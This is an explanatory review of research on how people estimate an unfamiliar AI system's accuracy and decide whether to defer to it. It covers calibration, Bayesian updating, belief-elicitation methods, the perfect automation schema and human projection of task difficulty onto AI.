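# Expected Accuracy and Deference: How People Judge an AI System They Know Nothing About

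## Deciding whether to follow an advisor of unknown accuracy

Expected accuracy is the share of questions of a given kind that a person believes an advisor answers correctly. The advisor can be a doctor, a stranger or software, though in recent research it is usually an AI system. People seldom know how often an AI system is right on the kind of question they are asking, so they act on an assumption that may be far wrong. Economists, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied that assumption in experiments, and philosophers who work on testimony (what a person may believe on another's word) have asked what people can reasonably assume.

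In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues ask people to decide whether to follow an AI whose accuracy they don't know. Each participant reads a transcript of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. A participant might pick Number Two as the real one, then later learn that an AI read the same transcript and picked Number Three. The participant is told nothing about the AI's accuracy, must submit one of the two guesses, and may win three dollars if it is right.

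Suppose the AI picks the right contestant in 40 of every 100 such transcripts, so its actual accuracy (p_a) is 40%. The participant expects it to be right about 70% of the time, which is its expected accuracy (p_e). This estimate is also a prior, the belief a person starts from, because the participant has seen no evidence about this AI on this task. The participant gives their own guess, say, a 50% chance of being right. This is their self-confidence (p_i), and it can also be mistaken. Participants show deference when they submit the AI's guess in place of their own or let the AI answer in the first place. A participant who wants the money will defer if p_e is higher than p_i.

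Calibration is the match between expected and actual accuracy, and this participant is poorly calibrated because p_e is 30 points above p_a. Whether the error leads to a worse choice depends on the participant's own chance of being right. If that chance is 50%, deferring lowers it to 40%, and the participant is overrelying, which means deferring when one's own answer is more likely to be right. If it is one in three, no better than picking a contestant at random, deferring is the better choice, although they made it for a bad reason. Underreliance means keeping one's own answer when the advisor's is more likely to be right. The participant's 70% prior could still be reasonable given what they knew, even though it was inaccurate.

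### Belief, trust and reliance

Engineers and psychologists encountered this problem in cockpits and factories before it arose with AI advice. Later work most often starts from a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, which begins with cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997. Lee and See traced them in part to a mismatch between people's trust and what the machine could do.

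Lee and See treated trust as an attitude: a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Expected accuracy is a belief, so it comes at the start of that chain, before trust, and reliance comes last because it is behaviour. Trust also depends on more than accuracy. Lee and See listed three grounds for it: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. Someone can think an AI system is highly accurate and still distrust the company that runs it.

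In their account, trust is appropriate when it matches capability. They called this match calibration, and used overtrust for trust that exceeds capability and distrust for trust that falls short of it. They added that trust should rise and fall with capability (resolution) and should distinguish between a system's functions (functional specificity). The last requirement is especially relevant now that people use the same AI system to correct grammar and plan trips. However, trust and capability have no common unit, so a rating of four out of five on a trust questionnaire can't be compared with an accuracy of 70%. The main reason for stating calibration in terms of belief is that expected and actual accuracy are both percentages, so one can subtract the first from the second.

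Even so, researchers often don't keep belief, attitude and behaviour separate. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) used people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust in it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes behavioural measures of trust, based on the principle that people who trust a system follow its advice and check it less. These substitutions are harmless as long as the three change together.

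People's trust in an advisor often does not match their use of it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students about where they turn for help with their studies. The students used AI systems constantly despite doubting them, and avoided asking teaching assistants, whom they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI terrible at mathematics but explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but earlier studies of machine operators found a similar pattern. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes studies in which operators reported high trust in an automated system but chose manual control, and others in which people with little trust relied on a poor system because they had too much else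 to do.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, used a larger sample and found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust ratings and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of the groups that saw different explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure. Either way, trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how often people follow the AI.

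### Bayes' rule and the strength of a prior

A person should change a prior as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds they should give a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds they gave it before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone thinks an unfamiliar AI is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or poor, meaning right 40% of the time. Their expected accuracy is the average, 60%. They check one answer and find it wrong. A poor AI errs 60% of the time and a good one 20%, so the odds are now 3 to 1 that the AI is poor, which leaves a 25% chance that it is good. Expected accuracy falls to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. A correct answer would have raised it to about 67%. If the person sees the error and lowers their estimate only to 55%, the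 change is too small, which researchers call conservative updating.

How far the rule moves a belief depends on how firmly the person held it. We can express this firmness by writing the prior as an imagined record of right and wrong answers (in statistics, a Beta distribution). One person's estimate of 60% accuracy may represent six right answers in ten imagined ones. A real error makes that six in eleven, or 55%. Another person's 60% may represent 60 right answers in a hundred, and the same error lowers it only to 59%. The ten and the hundred are the prior strengths. These two people start with the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, but they will disagree after it makes a handful of mistakes.

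Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured prior strength before the AI had answered anything. They asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, then what they would believe if its next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. Someone who answers 60%, 64% and 55% is reasoning as if from ten past observations. Some people give figures that are out of range or move in the wrong direction, so Biswas and colleagues had to set rules in advance for handling such replies.

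### Measuring expected accuracy

Logs of real conversations reveal little about what people expect, because they record what a user typed next and, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Researchers therefore ask people directly, most simply with a slider. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through three tasks with a simulated assistant and asked them, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to answer the next question correctly. A second slider measured confidence in their own ability. Participants rated trust separately, from 1 to 5, on items such as "I trust the system that will assist me in completing this task". Measuring belief, self-confidence and attitude separately lets researchers test which of them is associated with the decision to defer.

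Bhattacharya and colleagues asked for a count instead. Each participant saw the AI's guesses on five transcripts and then estimated how many were correct. Counts are easy to grasp, but they are coarse, since only six answers are possible, and they do not measure quite the same thing as a slider. The economist Paul Healy explains why in an online guide, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*. A belief about a frequency assigns a probability to each possible count, but the person has to name just one. If they are paid for getting the count exactly right, their best choice is the most likely one. Suppose someone gives the AI a 70% chance on each of five transcripts and treats them as independent. They expect 3.5 right answers on average, but the most likely number is four. They will answer "four", which a researcher converting counts to percentages will record as 80%. Healy recommends asking for the probability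 that one randomly chosen answer is right.

Economists worry that people who earn nothing by answering carefully will answer carelessly, so they design payments under which honesty earns the most. For participants' confidence in their own guesses, Bhattacharya and colleagues used the quadratic scoring rule. It pays about 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the guess is right and 1 − r² dollars if it is wrong, where r is the confidence the participant states, from 0 to 1. A participant who is really 70% sure and says so earns 79 cents on average. Claiming certainty would earn 70 cents, and leaving the slider at its starting position of 50 would earn 75. Honesty earns the most on average at every level of confidence, but in this example it earns only four cents more than not touching the slider. It is also only sure to be the best choice for people who care about average earnings and not about risk.

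A refinement, the binarized scoring rule, is close to ideal in theory. It deals with attitudes to risk by paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when participants had clear information about how the rule would pay them, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the payment figures. The published version (2022) describes the false reports as biased towards the centre of the scale. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two such payment schemes with simply asking participants for their beliefs. The schemes took more time and effort without making reports clearly more accurate, and errors were larger under the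 binarized rule. An unpaid slider therefore seems a reasonable way to measure beliefs. If answers cluster around 50 under an elaborate payment scheme, the scheme itself may have caused the clustering.

People who have just said that an AI is right four times in five may feel bound to act accordingly. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore asked about the AI's accuracy at the end, and they did not pay for correct answers. They then ran further groups in which they asked the question before showing the AI's guesses and paid $1.50 for a correct answer, to see whether timing and money changed the replies.

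### Measuring deference

Deference is easier to observe than belief, though experimenters count it in several ways. In the most common design, people answer alone, then see the advice and can revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. Researchers can use it to calculate a switch fraction, the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. Some studies also report an agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. This is harder to interpret because people who already agreed with the AI raise it without deferring. Bhattacharya and colleagues counted a switch only when the participant's guess differed from the AI's and the participant submitted the AI's.

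When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advisor's estimate. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advisor's. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

Delegation is the clearest measure of deference. Biswas and colleagues had participants choose on every trial between answering themselves and letting the AI answer for them. They distinguish this from consultation, in which a person takes ideas from an AI but still makes the decision. When people must choose before they see the AI's answer, they cannot base the choice on how plausible that answer looks, so they rely more on how accurate they expect the AI to be.

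Judging whether a given act of deference was a mistake is harder. Many studies count accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance; Raees and Papangelis found this measure of overreliance in 13 of their 22 studies. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this judges a decision by how it turned out. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a person who is right on 60 cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the person does best by always following the AI. Yet doing so would count as overreliance on the ten questions the AI gets wrong. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they defer too little, but under the usual measures most of the loss is attributed to accepting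 wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two give different answers. The appropriate level is that of an ideal reasoner who applies Bayes' rule to the same information, and people overrely when they are above it and underrely when they are below it. Guo and colleagues also separate the loss from deferring too often or too rarely from the loss from deferring on the wrong questions. A mistaken expectation of the AI's accuracy mainly increases the first loss. The second can remain even when someone knows the AI's overall accuracy exactly, because that figure doesn't show which questions the AI gets wrong.

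## The accuracy people assume when told nothing

In the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants expected the AI to pick the real contestant about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three contestants would succeed only a third of the time, so participants thought the AI was nearly twice as good as guessing. On a yes-or-no question, 60% would be just ten percentage points better than guessing. The same expected accuracy in two experiments can therefore reflect very different opinions of AI.

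These participants gave a count out of five, so 60% corresponds to three. People who have no idea will probably choose two or three, the middle options, and an average of three is only half a point above the midpoint of 2.5. Some of the 60% may therefore come from a habit of answering in the middle, in which case it is weak evidence of what people think of AI.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 American adults, with an average age of 42, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All of them had made at least 100 earlier submissions on the site, so they had more practice than most people at putting opinions on a scale. Each participant used a slider to give a starting estimate before each of three tasks, which were checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. Only the estimate before the first task was a prior in the strict sense,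 because by the second task participants had seen how the AI did on ten questions of another kind. Of the 720 starting estimates, 480 came from people who had already seen the AI's results on an earlier task.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a game involving a predictor, which was either an AI or a random generator. Participants rated the predictor's accuracy on a slider from "always wrong" to "always correct". The ratings of the random generator provide a baseline. If people rate an AI at 60 and a random generator at 50, they credit the AI with ten points of skill, but if they rate both at 60, they probably have no particular opinion of AI. However, participants gave their ratings after making their choice in the game, and they may have adjusted their beliefs to fit that choice.

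### What an average of 60% can hide

An average near 60% could come from people who all expect roughly 60% accuracy. It could also come from a mix of people who say 50% because they have no idea and others who expect somewhat higher accuracy, or from a mix of enthusiasts and doubters. The table gives an invented example of each, assuming that people defer whenever they expect the AI to be more accurate than they are.

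| Beliefs in the group | Average belief | Share who defer when 55% sure of their own answer | Share who defer when 75% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Half say 50%, half expect 70% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Half expect 30%, half expect 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

If the AI is right 60% of the time, the average belief is exactly correct in every row, but everyone in the bottom row is wrong by 30 points. Researchers can't tell from the mean alone that people are well calibrated, and it is a poor guide to how many will defer, so they need to report the whole distribution of answers.

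If many answers sit at exactly 50%, people may be using the number to mean "I don't know". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) checked for this kind of bunching in a different task, where participants saw photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. Their answers did not cluster at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. When the researchers divided the scale into ten equal bands, the average participant put about 35% of their answers in the band they used most, so answers varied from one photograph to the next. This shows that people can use a probability scale with some care when they have evidence. A face offers clues to age, but an undescribed AI offers almost none to its accuracy, so people may still give round numbers when they rate it.

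Even a single person's estimate of 60% doesn't show how firmly they hold it. The person in the earlier example, who was unsure whether an AI was good or poor, would drop from 60% to 50% after a single error, as if they had already seen it get three of five answers right. Someone who felt certain of the 60% would stay there. If both are 55% sure of their own answers, both will defer at the start, but after one error only the person who was certain of the 60% will still defer.

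Biswas and colleagues also asked participants what they would believe after a right or a wrong answer, and we can use the replies to tell these two people apart. But while people can readily say how accurate they expect an AI to be, many struggle to give a coherent account of how sure they are. Biswas and colleagues could analyse 3,430 changes of belief under their strictest check on the replies, and 6,560 when they filled the gaps with assumed prior strengths of 5, 10 or 20 observations. Nearly half of the larger set therefore came from people whose replies did not pass the strict check.

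### Believers and sceptics

People probably differ widely in their starting beliefs. In the data from Biswas and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher, so people at opposite ends of the scale would start about 34 points apart. Each extra point of AI literacy was associated with a starting estimate about 2 points higher. More literate participants were not necessarily better calibrated, because the simulated AI was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time depending on the task, and a higher estimate was closer to the truth in some tasks and further from it in others.

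Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, sorted people into believers and sceptics by asking whether AI or humans would be more accurate at a task. They ran the experiment with 87 students at the University of Osaka in 2023 and 2024, then with another 133 in 2025. Each student read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written ten, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) had generated ten, and ten began with human text and ended with machine text. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, then saw another estimate and could revise their own. Depending on the group, the other estimate came from ChatGPT running GPT-4, from other students or, in 2025, from academic linguists. The students did not find out how accurate anyone had been until the end, so they had to rely on what they already believed about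 the source and on how plausible each estimate looked.

The averages and regression results that Fu and Hanaki report imply that, among students who received ChatGPT's advice, about a third in the earlier sessions and about two-fifths in 2025 expected AI to be more accurate than humans. In the earlier sessions, these students moved about 71% of the way from their own estimate toward ChatGPT's, while the others moved about 53%. In 2025 the figures were about 64% and 41%.

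In the earlier sessions, the students answered the question about AI and humans after the 30 articles, so those who had relied on ChatGPT may have decided afterwards that it must be good. In 2025 they answered before starting, and the gap between believers and sceptics was at least as large, so justification after the fact can't explain all of the gap.

The sceptics had said that humans would be more accurate, yet in the earlier sessions they still moved about halfway to ChatGPT's estimate. Students who received a fellow student's estimate moved only 33% of the way to it on average, compared with 59% for ChatGPT's. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by its precision, meaning the inverse of its expected squared error. If the students did this, they treated ChatGPT as nearly one and a half times as precise as themselves and a fellow student as about half as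 precise.

Neither assumption was accurate. Fu and Hanaki scored each estimate from 0 to 1 by its distance from the truth, so an estimate 28 points off scored 0.72. ChatGPT's estimates averaged 0.721 and the fellow students' averaged 0.719. Someone who answered 50 every time would have scored 0.603. The difference between the two advisors was statistically detectable but far too small to justify giving one nearly twice the weight of the other. The students' own first estimates averaged 0.708, so they had little reason to rate a classmate's judgment below their own.

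In 2025, the students moved 55% of the way toward a linguist's estimate, 51% toward ChatGPT's and 32% toward an earlier student's. The linguists' estimates were the least accurate of the three, at 0.692, although Fu and Hanaki had paid the students for accuracy but not the linguists. Fu and Hanaki conclude that people rely most on experts. The results clearly show that the students relied least on their peers, but not that they relied more on linguists than on ChatGPT. Each student gave up to 30 answers, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. In the regressions that allow for this, the gap between linguists and ChatGPT is about 0.05, roughly the standard error of either estimate, so it could easily be due to chance.

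The wording of the belief question caused another problem. Students who had said humans would be more accurate than AI gave the linguists no more weight than students who had said the opposite. They may have been thinking of ordinary people when they answered. Asking people about "humans" can't establish what they expect of a linguist, and the same may be true of asking about "AI" to learn what they expect of a particular chatbot.

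Students who used ChatGPT on more days of the week did not give advice more weight, once Fu and Hanaki controlled for the source of the advice and the student's beliefs. Average use rose from 1.2 days a week in 2023 to 2.1 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025, but the weight students gave ChatGPT's advice peaked in 2024 and then fell. Greater familiarity may have taught students about its mistakes. It's hard to tell, because Fu and Hanaki also moved the belief question to the start in the 2025 sessions, which may have made students think harder about whom to trust. Engineering students and those with programming experience gave advice more weight than others did, but that result combines all the sources, so it may reflect a general willingness to take advice and have nothing to do with AI.

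### The perfect automation schema

In the earlier sessions, when the students in Osaka revised an estimate after seeing ChatGPT's, they adopted its figure exactly in 18% of cases, compared with 4% when the estimate came from a fellow student. Someone who thought ChatGPT was almost always right would have copied it nearly every time, so the students did not treat it as nearly flawless. Yet a well-known hypothesis in automation research, the perfect automation schema, holds that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. A schema is a set of expectations that people bring to a new case.

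Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) inferred the schema from a conflict between students' opinions of automated aids and their use of them. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task, in which they could draw on an automated aid or a human one. The students said they favoured the automated aids, but during the task they tended to rely on themselves and neglected the automated aids more than the human ones. Dzindolet and colleagues could explain both results by assuming that the students initially expected the machine to be perfect. On this account, the machine's errors shocked the students and they stopped using it, whereas they expected a human to make mistakes and were not put off by them.

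The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Opinions and behaviour can differ for many reasons unrelated to accuracy, as with the graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but asked an AI for help. People might speak well of machines in general and still feel more comfortable working with a person. To confirm the schema, researchers would have to measure what people expect before they see an error, then show that those with the highest expectations react worst to it.

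The schema also combines high expected accuracy with the belief that machines either work or don't, but a person can hold the first without the second. Two people might both expect a machine to be right 95% of the time. One treats this expectation like a record of 19 right answers in 20. A single error makes the record 19 in 21, and their expectation slips to about 90%. The other also believes that machines either work or don't. They give a 90% chance that this one never errs and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time, which also averages 95%. One error convinces them that it is faulty, so their expectation drops to 50%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, so a collapse of confidence after one mistake can come from an unreasonable prior rather than an overreaction to the error.

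Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, found a similar separation using a questionnaire they wrote. One scale measured high expectations of automation, and the other measured all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works or is useless. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted them. The two scales were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, while people with high expectations did not. Huber and colleagues suggested treating the two as separate traits and using the term "perfect automation schema" only for all-or-none thinking.

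This makes the schema much weaker evidence about priors than it seemed. If all-or-none thinking is what makes people unforgiving, a sharp loss of trust after an error is no evidence that they started out expecting near-perfection. A questionnaire score for high expectations also can't be converted into a percentage, because someone who agrees strongly that machines perform well may have 80% in mind, or 99%.

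Gibson, Capiola and colleagues report that the original questionnaire had poor internal consistency, which means that answers to items intended to measure the same trait did not correlate well. Noisy measurement makes traits look less related than they are, so the weak correlation between the two scales may understate the relation between the traits. If the true correlation were 0.5 and each scale had a reliability of 0.6, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.3. Gibson and colleagues built a new questionnaire with more consistent scales, but it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. All three outcomes were opinions or intentions, which can differ from what people do.

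It is hard to infer what people expected of an aid from how they rate it after using it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, and suggests the schema as a possible cause. If the schema is the cause, people should overestimate the aid before they use it and underestimate it afterwards. But low ratings at the end of an experiment are equally consistent with people having expected little from the start. The paper also describes an experiment by Pop and colleagues with a simulated X-ray task, in which the aid's reliability changed partway through. People with high expectations of automation adjusted their estimates more than others did after the change. That seems to conflict with the finding that high expectations did not predict a loss of trust, but both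 results may be right, because trust and expected accuracy need not change together.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*. Participants in an online experiment judged simulated medical X-rays with support from an advisor described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was flawless at first, then included errors, then became flawless again. Participants trusted the expert more than the AI and thought the expert more reliable. Trust fell after the errors and recovered later, and participants forgave all three advisors to the same degree. The results therefore supported neither part of the schema, because the AI had no initial advantage over the expert and its errors did not reduce trust more than the humans' errors did.

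Based on such results, *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines an opposite pattern, in which people trust AI less than human support but forgive both equally after failure. The definition is too broad if it covers all human support, because participants in the X-ray experiment rated the AI above the novice. The Osaka results were similar, with ChatGPT well ahead of fellow students and roughly level with linguists. Much of the disagreement over whether people expect more of machines or of humans may therefore result from which humans the researchers chose for comparison. The machines have also changed. People today probably imagine something different when they hear "AI" than people in 2002 did when they heard "automated aid", so expectations could have fallen since Dzindolet and colleagues ran their experiments, and both sets of findings could be correct.

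## Judging AI by what is hard for humans

People who know nothing about an AI can still estimate how hard a question would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people use this estimate to guess whether the AI will answer correctly. They call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. Before seeing any answers, people expect an AI to do better on questions they find easy. Projection also affects what they conclude from its answers. A chatbot that can't count the letters in "strawberry" looks stupid because people judge it as they would judge a person who couldn't.

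### Ability and difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux base their model on how people judge each other. An observer assumes that an agent, human or AI, has a single level of ability in a subject such as mathematics, and that each task has a single level of difficulty. The agent's chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the task's difficulty. The observer also assumes that success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and that failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability. Designers of standardised tests make similar assumptions when they estimate a student's proficiency from right and wrong answers.

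Suppose an able agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 70% and 20%. An observer who thinks the agent is equally likely to be able or weak expects it to solve 40% of hard tasks. The table shows what Bayes' rule implies after the observer sees a single result.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is able | Expected accuracy on another hard task |
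|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| It fails an easy task | 14% | 26% |
| It fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| It passes an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| It passes a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Weak agents fail easy tasks six times as often as able ones (30% against 5%) but fail hard tasks only twice as often (80% against 40%), which is why failing an easy task lowers people's estimate of an agent's ability more than failing a hard one.

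This reasoning is sound if the agent and the observer find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard. But if a good AI solves 90% of tasks and a poor one solves 50%, whether humans find the tasks easy or hard, then a failure on either kind leaves a 17% chance that the AI is good. An observer then has no reason to be more alarmed by a failure on an easy task.

Dreyfuss and Raux model how difficult a person thinks a task is for the AI as λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI), where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). They derive this formula by assuming that people have only a vague impression of what is difficult for an AI, and combine that impression with a starting guess based on what is difficult for humans. The vaguer the impression, the more weight a careful reasoner gives the starting guess, and the larger λ becomes. Someone who knows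 almost nothing about AI would therefore project heavily even if they reasoned perfectly.

### Predicting answers to mathematics problems

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans would be a poor predictor of an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023, they tested ChatGPT 3.5 on the problems, and it solved 82% of them. It failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly everyone got right.

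They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. For each of ten problems, participants gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered correctly. For every ten-point rise in a problem's difficulty, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

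Their average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right because they were too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones, and the two errors cancelled out. Their predictions were nearly useless for telling which problems ChatGPT would get wrong. They explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in people's results. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because ChatGPT's result on each problem is a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict than an average over about 40 people.

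The shallower slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux think at least some of the difference arises because people believe machines are better at mathematics. Anyone who thinks an agent is very able will expect it to solve most hard problems too, so their predictions can't fall far as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, the slope for humans was −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT.

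The 80% average is well above the 60% that participants expected of the AI in the game-show experiment. Computers are obviously good at mathematics, and Dreyfuss and Raux had also shown participants some examples of ChatGPT doing other tasks. In 43% of predictions, participants gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of being right, but only 3% of participants did so on every problem. People can be certain that a machine is right on some questions and still doubt it on others, which a single rating of the machine would hide.

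Participants had to attempt each problem before predicting, so any struggle was fresh in their minds, which probably strengthened the effect. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot without trying it first has less sense of its difficulty to project onto the AI.

Participants next saw how the agent had done on one other problem, either very easy or very hard for people, and revised a prediction they had made about a hard problem. As the model implies, they raised their expectations of ChatGPT more after it solved a hard problem and lowered them more after it failed an easy one. Success on a typical hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on a typical easy one, according to the estimates, but for failures the difference was only about 5 points. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this is because people also generalise directly between similar problems. Failing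 an easy problem is a bad sign about ability, but an easy problem has little in common with the hard one that participants were predicting.

### Delegating to "Morgan" or to a black box

Projection can also distort decisions about which work to give an AI. If an AI beats people at hard tasks, a person who fully projects will conclude that it has more ability than people and so must beat them at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to use it for only one kind of task. In an extension of their model where the AI improves over time, this person adopts it too late and then uses it too widely.

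In the experiment that tested this, participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

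Dreyfuss and Raux gave 59 participants an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. The other 58 got "a black box", described without any human references, which Dreyfuss and Raux expected to discourage projection. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group adopted the AI fully, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group, at 55% compared with 73%. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants had fully adopted the black box than Morgan, but optimal choices were no more common. Many people in that sample seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by school level and ran the experiment again. The evidence that the black box improved decisions therefore comes from the 117 people in the second experiment, with a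 p-value of 0.046.

The humanlike presentation had its clearest effect on participants' priors. Before seeing any of the 60 results, they expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones, compared with 75% and 63% for the black box. The AI was the same in both cases, but expected accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher when it had a name, a logo and some animation than when it was deliberately anonymous. The study had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from the words "black box", which could put people off.

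These figures make it less certain that projection explains the choices. At the start, expected accuracy fell by 10 points from easy to hard problems with Morgan and by 12 points with the black box, so on average the black-box group relied on human difficulty just as much. By the end, the Morgan group expected the AI to solve about 71% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, so on average they no longer expected difficulty to matter. They also thought people solved 72% of the easy problems, which made the AI look about as good as people on those problems. The black-box group thought the AI solved 61% of the easy problems and people 69%, which made the right choice more obvious. Much of the difference in adoption could come from general optimism about Morgan.

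Dreyfuss and Raux have two replies. First, the gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 points when they controlled for participants' starting beliefs, though participants' beliefs when they made the final choice may still have affected it. Second, in the earlier sample, people who expected more of Morgan on easy problems also tended to expect more of it on hard ones, while the two beliefs were only weakly related for the black box. This suggests that people were more inclined to think of Morgan than the black box as having one general level of ability.

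Giving every problem to the AI was also a small mistake in this experiment. It would get 13.2 of the last 20 problems right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split and only 10.1 for giving every problem to people.

### Mistakes no person would make

Projection may also affect how people react to different kinds of AI mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a user's question with prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. Staff have checked every answer, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have mistaken the question for one about installation than for one about baby food.

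Parents rated how useful real answers from Dewey were and how likely a reasonable person would be to make the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux used the ratings to build five pairs of failures. The two failures in each pair were replies to the same underlying question and were about equally useless, but one was a more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two failures, either the reasonable versions or the unreasonable ones.

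Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy after seeing it fail, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw unreasonable failures. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of that group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw unreasonable failures (about six people) used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group (about fifteen). Because so few people used it, the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

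Dreyfuss and Raux consider the unreasonable failures no more informative than the reasonable ones, because Dewey measures similarity between texts in its own way and most of its answers are useful. But the participants didn't know how Dewey worked, so as far as they knew, advice on baby food in reply to a question about car seats might have been a sign of a badly built system.

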